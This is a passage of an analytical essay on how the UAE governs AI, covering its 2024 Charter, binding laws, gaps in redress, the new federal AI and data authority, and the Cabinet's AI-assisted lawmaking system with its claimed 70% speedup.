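The UAE government issued *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* in July 2024. Its twelve principles fall roughly into four groups. Six concern protection: safety, algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency, human oversight, and governance and accountability. Three, titled human-machine ties, human commitment and peaceful coexistence, concern how people and machines should live together. Two promote AI, through technological excellence and through public awareness and access. The last is a commitment to follow treaties and existing law.

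The Charter's wording is much looser than that of the 2022 guidelines. It refers to "the highest safety standards" without naming any, and says the government "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". An enforceable version would require a specific company to withdraw a dangerous system and put someone in charge of checking. The oversight clause refers to the "irreplaceable value of human judgment" but reserves no decision for a human. The accountability clause says the UAE "adopts a responsible and proactive stance" but does not specify who must answer to whom.

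The Charter sets no duties for companies and creates no regulator, complaints procedure or penalties. The government's web page about it, *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists expected outcomes that include more investment, better public services and a higher place in global rankings, but not fewer people harmed by AI.

Ashraf Keshk, a researcher in Bahrain, welcomed the Charter in Derasat's *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, but thought the Gulf states might also need a unified law like the EU's. The UAE addresses legal obligations in the Charter's twelfth principle, which stresses compliance with international treaties and local laws. People's protection therefore depends on what those laws require and whether anyone enforces them.

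### What is binding

Two law firms have surveyed the main laws that apply to AI, Latham & Watkins in *AI in the UAE* (2025) and HSF Kramer in a 2026 guide. HSF Kramer still finds no federal legislation specific to AI.

| Law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal data protection decree-law, 2021 | Requires lawful processing of personal data, including by AI, and lets people object to some automated decisions | In force, but without its detailed regulations as of June 2026 |
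| Federal cybercrime decree-law, 2021 | Targets false information and unauthorised access in any electronic system | In force; AI is not mentioned |
| Dubai's autonomous-vehicle law, 2023 | Requires a licence for every self-driving vehicle on the road | In force throughout Dubai, including its free zones |
| DIFC data protection rules | Cover autonomous systems and give people a right to human review of fully automated decisions | In force inside the DIFC only |
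| Federal decree-law on future projects, 2018 | Lets the Cabinet grant interim licences and temporary exemptions | In force |

Dubai's vehicle law is the best argument for Al Olama's approach. The transport authority approves safety standards, decides which routes the vehicles may take and carries out inspections. Operators must maintain the vehicles and can be liable for damage. The law didn't need to define AI in general, and a single rule for all AI could hardly have been so specific. Dubai's health authority also requires independent validation of medical AI, which may support doctors' decisions but not replace them.

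The data protection law is far weaker in practice than on paper. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that the government had not issued the regulations needed to apply the law's rules on people's rights, data transfers and breaches, or clearly made any authority responsible for supervising private companies. Almost five years after the decree-law, mainland businesses still did not know exactly what they had to do. Unfinished regulation, rather than too much of it, had created the uncertainty that Smart Dubai had feared would discourage innovation.

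In the DIFC, by contrast, the data protection commissioner issues decisions and imposes sanctions. The zone still attracts AI companies and offers them a special licence. So enforceable rules don't necessarily drive business away, though the DIFC also has advantages, such as its English-language courts, that may outweigh the cost of complying.

The 2018 decree-law is the legal basis for RegLab (short for Regulations Lab), the federal government's *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme that lets firms test a technology under temporary permission before permanent rules exist. The Cabinet can license a project that no existing law covers, or exempt a project from a law that would block it, while officials draft a permanent law. This fits Al Olama's wish to understand a technology before regulating it. It also gives the state leverage, because a firm needs permission to take part. But a company whose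 product is already legal, as most AI software is, has no reason to apply.

Newer rules on AI content mostly bind the government. Dubai has introduced icons that show how much of a document a human or a machine produced. They are mandatory for Dubai government bodies and those working with them but optional for everyone else, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *An analysis of Dubai's new Human-Machine Collaboration Classification System*. The Government of Dubai also has an AI policy that covers all its departments. The federal government went further for children and barred under-15s from social media. This rule fits the use-based approach because it covers one kind of product.

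### Redress for people harmed by AI

If an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant on the mainland, the applicant cannot rely on the Charter or the ethics guidelines in court. The most likely route to compensation is a negligence claim, which Latham & Watkins thinks could cover careless design or oversight of an AI system. HSF Kramer finds no relevant AI case law on the mainland or in the two financial free zones, so it is unclear how a court would treat such a claim. The applicant would also need to know how the system reached its decision, but outside particular sectors, providing an explanation is largely voluntary.

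Officials can reply that a general AI act would not automatically help the rejected applicant either, since the EU's rules on hiring software do not apply yet. They can also point out that the UAE adds binding rules where the danger is clear, as with cars. Both points are fair, but neither helps the applicant. A right to human review would help. On the mainland, Article 18 of the 2021 data protection decree-law already lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them and, with some exceptions, ask for a human to review them. But applicants can hardly rely on it until the government issues the law's detailed regulations and clearly puts someone in charge of enforcing it.

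### One authority to promote and oversee

The federal authority that Sheikh Mohammed announced in June 2026 could close some of these gaps. It reports directly to the Cabinet and combines the national AI office, the telecoms regulator's digital-government arm and the UAE Data Office, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. The Data Office was supposed to enforce the data protection law, but Morgan Lewis reports that it never became fully operational.

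The authority can propose legislation, set standards for managing data and AI, and ensure compliance "across federal entities", meaning ministries and federal agencies. The announcement mentions no power to inspect or fine private companies, and the Cabinet still decides which bills go forward.

Under Al Olama, the same authority must also promote the digital economy and run AI platforms for the government. The government plans to train 80,000 of its workers to use AI agents, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026). If one of those agents mishandles tax records, the officials who investigate may work for the body that promoted the agents or built the platform. The authority faces a similar conflict over privacy, because it has inherited the role of data protection regulator along with the task of getting federal bodies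 to share more data.

Similarly, Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council has both regulated AI projects and overseen investment in them since 2024, according to Latham & Watkins. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission once both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because it had both roles.

There is a case for combining the roles. Morgan Lewis argues that dividing responsibility among several bodies had left it unclear who regulated what, and that growth and good regulation need not conflict. A single authority can also concentrate scarce expertise. These are good reasons to put AI policy in one place, but the officials who make the policy don't also have to judge whether it has harmed someone. The government could keep the authority and give complaints and audits to a separate body, much as the DIFC has a commissioner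 for data protection.

The authority makes binding rules easier to write, but its creation is weak evidence that the UAE wants many more of them. The obvious test is whether it issues the data protection regulations. Morgan Lewis reports that businesses expect the authority to finish them, though AI and digital government may take priority in its first year. The regulations would only complete a law passed in 2021, so the government could issue them without changing its mind about a general AI act.

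## Using AI to write and revise laws

The UAE's most ambitious plan for AI and the law is to build a system that would help officials write and revise laws on any subject, which the Cabinet approved in April 2025. *AI-assisted lawmaking* means using AI to research, draft, compare and propose changes to laws. It is different from making laws about AI, and a government can do either without the other. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written, according to *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Costa Rica did both when it used ChatGPT to draft a law on AI, according to the OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery*.

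The UAE's plan still bears on AI regulation, because it could make any law, including one on AI, easier to correct.

### What the Cabinet approved

On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat. The office's main task is to build a database that links all federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. AI would use the database to find gaps and contradictions, follow new legislation abroad and track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy. It would then regularly suggest amendments.

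In May the General Secretariat explained the plan to more than 120 officials. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) says the Secretariat introduced the plan because regulations had multiplied, some duplicated or overlapped one another, and officials found it extremely hard to keep them up to date. This is a sensible job for AI, which can compare thousands of texts without tiring. Ohio set a precedent in 2020, when it began using AI to revise its administrative code. According to Schneier on Security, Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, claims that the effort removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation.

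The General Secretariat also wants to simulate a law's effects before issuing it, and to connect laws directly to government databases so that compliance becomes automatic. Automatic compliance goes beyond lawmaking because it uses AI to apply existing rules. Abu Dhabi has separately started doing this with OpenAI, deploying a compliance system that turns government policy into machine-readable rules, according to The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026).

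### An imagined amendment

An invented example shows how the lawmaking system might work. Suppose a federal consumer law written before online marketplaces existed requires "the seller" to refund faulty goods. Some courts have ordered the marketplace to pay, while others have ordered the merchant who sold through it to do so.

| Stage | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Links the law to the conflicting rulings and to a rise in complaints | Nobody yet, though officials chose the data it watches |
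| Taking it up | Summarises how other countries treat marketplaces | Officials decide whether the law needs to change |
| Drafting | Writes a clause that makes the marketplace pay if the merchant doesn't respond within 14 days | Legal specialists correct or reject the draft |
| Testing | Estimates the effect on refunds, prices and small merchants | Officials decide which effects matter |
| Review | Advises ministers | A ministerial council makes a recommendation to the Cabinet |
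| Enactment | Has no formal role | The Cabinet approves the bill, and the constitutional process follows |
| Follow-up | Tracks refunds and suggests corrections | Officials decide whether to start again |

The later stages are better documented than the earlier ones. The General Secretariat has said that human legislators will approve and issue the rules, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* describes the council's role. Officials have described the division of work in the earlier stages only in general terms.

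People make every formal decision here, but the AI strongly influences which problems they consider. They can reject a bad proposal, but may never notice a problem the system failed to flag. The choice of measures matters too, because if the amendment is judged by whether complaints fall, it could look successful even if marketplaces had responded by dropping small merchants.

### What "up to 70%" means

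The Cabinet expected the system to "accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent" by saving time on research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) misstated this under its headline as automating 70% of lawmaking, although the article itself gave the figure as a gain in speed. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reported the gain as already achieved. In the same month, the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence made an unrelated forecast that AI could reduce the Dubai government's overheads by 70%, as reported by Al Khawaldeh (2025) in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws*.

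Neither the Cabinet's announcement nor the May briefing gave a baseline, such as the average time it takes to make a federal law. The nearest thing to one was the General Secretariat's hope of shortening the process "from months to weeks".

The size of the intended speedup is also unclear. If lawmaking becomes 70% faster, a law that used to take ten months would take about six (10 ÷ 1.7). But Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE Cabinet approves AI-powered legislative system* describes the aim as reducing the time by up to 70%, which could cut the same law to three months, making the process more than three times as fast.

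The time saved also depends on which stages AI speeds up. If research and drafting take 40% of the time, an AI that did both instantly would shorten the process by only 40%. To save 70%, AI has to speed up stages that account for at least 70% of the time. Schneier on Security doubts that this is possible, because drafting is rarely the bottleneck. Amending and bargaining take most of the time, even when only a small ruling elite is involved.

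Hesham Elrafei, who drafts laws in the UAE, contrasts the new approach with parliaments where bills get stuck in "endless political debates", according to Scottish Legal News' *United Arab Emirates to use AI to write laws*. Research and drafting probably make up more of the process in the UAE if little time goes to debate, so AI could save a larger share of it. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the 70% figure is plausible without knowing how long each stage takes now.

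### From Davos to late 2026

The government set out its plans more fully in a white paper launched at Davos in January 2026. The General Secretariat wrote it with the consultancy PwC and Presight, part of the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). PwC is also helping to design the system, so the paper is not an independent assessment of it.

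The paper's central idea is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's whole regulatory system, including the law of the two financial free zones. Officials could use it to check how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. Under a framework called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, AI assists and people decide at every critical point, which is more specific than the 2024 Charter's praise of human judgment. One of the paper's principles is that clear and coherent legislation comes before "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. This is a welcome change from the earlier announcement, which emphasized speed.

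Maryam Al Hammadi, minister of state and secretary-general of the Cabinet, gave similar assurances at Davos. She said that agility had to strengthen constitutional safeguards and that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports that she said AI can advise while a human is in command, but qualified this with "at this stage".

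AI already has a formal advisory role in the UAE Cabinet. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the ministerial council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports that the system will analyse their decisions immediately and offer technical advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the role in the present tense. The government does not appear to have published any of the system's advice, so its influence on decisions is unknown.

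The assurances about human control are harder to reconcile with the government's wider push for AI agents. When Sheikh Mohammed announced that plan in April 2026, he said AI could now carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". He also said the government would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the technology, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Although he did not propose to let AI enact laws, a minister judged partly on speed has a reason to accept the AI's draft instead of sending it back.

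On 20 November 2026, Al Bayan reported that Al Hammadi still described the lawmaking system as under development and the 70% figure as a target. She hoped to offer the system to federal and local government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, with specialists reviewing its drafts.

There is no public evidence that the UAE has used the system to draft a law. A review of 2025 legislation by the news site Emirates7 describes none of the laws as AI-drafted, though officials could have used ordinary chatbots without mentioning it. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor behind Porto Alegre's ordinance, didn't tell colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until they had passed it unanimously.

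### Errors, hidden favours and public scrutiny

When the Cabinet announced the plan, the Oxford researcher Vincent Straub warned that AI models still "hallucinate", or make things up. "We can't trust them," he said in the Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025). Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at Bath University, thought a system might propose something "really, really weird" that made sense only to a machine. Models have improved a lot since then, and people also make mistakes. Schneier on Security cites a typo in a 900-page US law that nearly brought down the country's health care reforms in 2015, before the Supreme Court excused it.

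Hashem Al Ahdal, of the UAE law firm BSA, wants public bodies to require human review before they submit any draft for approval. A competent lawyer should notice a strange proposal, but is more likely to miss a plausible clause with an unexpected effect, especially if drafts arrive faster and the number of reviewers stays the same.

Researchers told the Financial Times that bias can enter through the data used to train a model. Schneier on Security sees the main danger as the people who direct the AI. AI makes it easy to write a law with thousands of special cases, and a powerful person could hide a favour in one of them. Readers may not notice such loopholes, which the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", until they take effect. In the UAE, AI would give hereditary rulers new tools to write and enforce the policies they already prefer.

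The essay still concludes that AI-written law is "not necessarily terrible". AI can also spread power, and the most promising part of the Emirati plan is the interactive platforms where the public could comment on legislation. AI would be good at finding loopholes too, but this protects the public only if people outside the government can examine a draft before it becomes law.

All the new federal laws that Emirates7 lists for 2025 are decree-laws, which don't need the Federal National Council's approval. Legal experts quoted in *AI to suggest updates to UAE laws* (Barakat, 2025) expected the system to bring the public closer to the legal process, and Al Hammadi said at Davos that it would collect feedback on proposed laws. Collecting feedback would be an improvement, but ministers who receive a summary of comments don't have to answer them. The government could fix much of this by publishing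 the AI's draft and the public's comments beside each finished law, so that anyone could see what officials had changed.

### What quick revision does to the case against early AI law

Al Olama's main objection to over-regulation is that the damage lasts. The Cabinet's system weakens that objection because a bad rule does less damage if the government repeals it sooner, though the Cabinet has not presented the system as a reason to regulate AI sooner. If a rule costs companies 10 million dirhams a month, repealing it after three months instead of ten cuts the total cost from roughly 100 million to 30 million. Some damage would outlast the repeal, since a company that has moved to Singapore may not come back.

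The UAE can revise laws quickly without the new system. Al Hammadi said at Davos that the government had changed 90% of its laws in four years. Slow drafting is unlikely to explain why the data protection law went so long without its detailed regulations.

Waiting to regulate is also much safer for a government that can pass a law within weeks of the first harm. On the same Davos panel, Arab News reports, Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, argued that regulators should deal with problems as they arise instead of imagining them in advance. The UAE is taking roughly this approach to self-driving vehicles at the federal level. Al Bayan reports that they already operate commercially after tests through RegLab, and that officials are preparing a Cabinet decision to regulate them.

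Faster lawmaking therefore makes it less damaging to regulate too early or too late. Which risk is worth taking depends on whether the harm can be undone. The government can pay a wrongly refused benefit later, but it cannot reverse a death. Faster lawmaking also helps only once the government has noticed the harm. It would have made little difference in Al Olama's social media example, where governments were slow even to discuss solutions. Tracking the effects of laws might help more, if it covers harms that no existing law addresses.

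Companies would have less legal certainty in exchange for this flexibility. Marie Chowdhry, a Dubai lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects rules to change more often and authorities to watch businesses more closely. But Mondaq's *The UAE's Legal System Enters a New Era* predicts that the system will increase legal certainty. Both could be right, because removing contradictions makes the current law clearer but frequent amendments make future law harder to predict. The second effect matters a lot to a hospital buying a diagnostic system that it will use for ten years.

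One way to limit this drawback is to keep the basic duties stable and change only the technical details. The columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji wrote in Al Bayan in October 2026 that the UAE should base flexible AI law on clear principles and divide responsibility among those who develop, operate and use the systems. Al Tunaiji concluded that a state that sets rules early is better able to help shape the future, which is nearly the opposite of the official argument for holding back.

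Al Hammadi has also said that laws should rest on fixed principles. In November she gave the example of a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues. She said the applicant must get fair treatment, know who is responsible and be able to challenge a wrong or biased decision. Those guarantees would make a good core for a law on AI, and lawmakers could adopt them before the technology matures.
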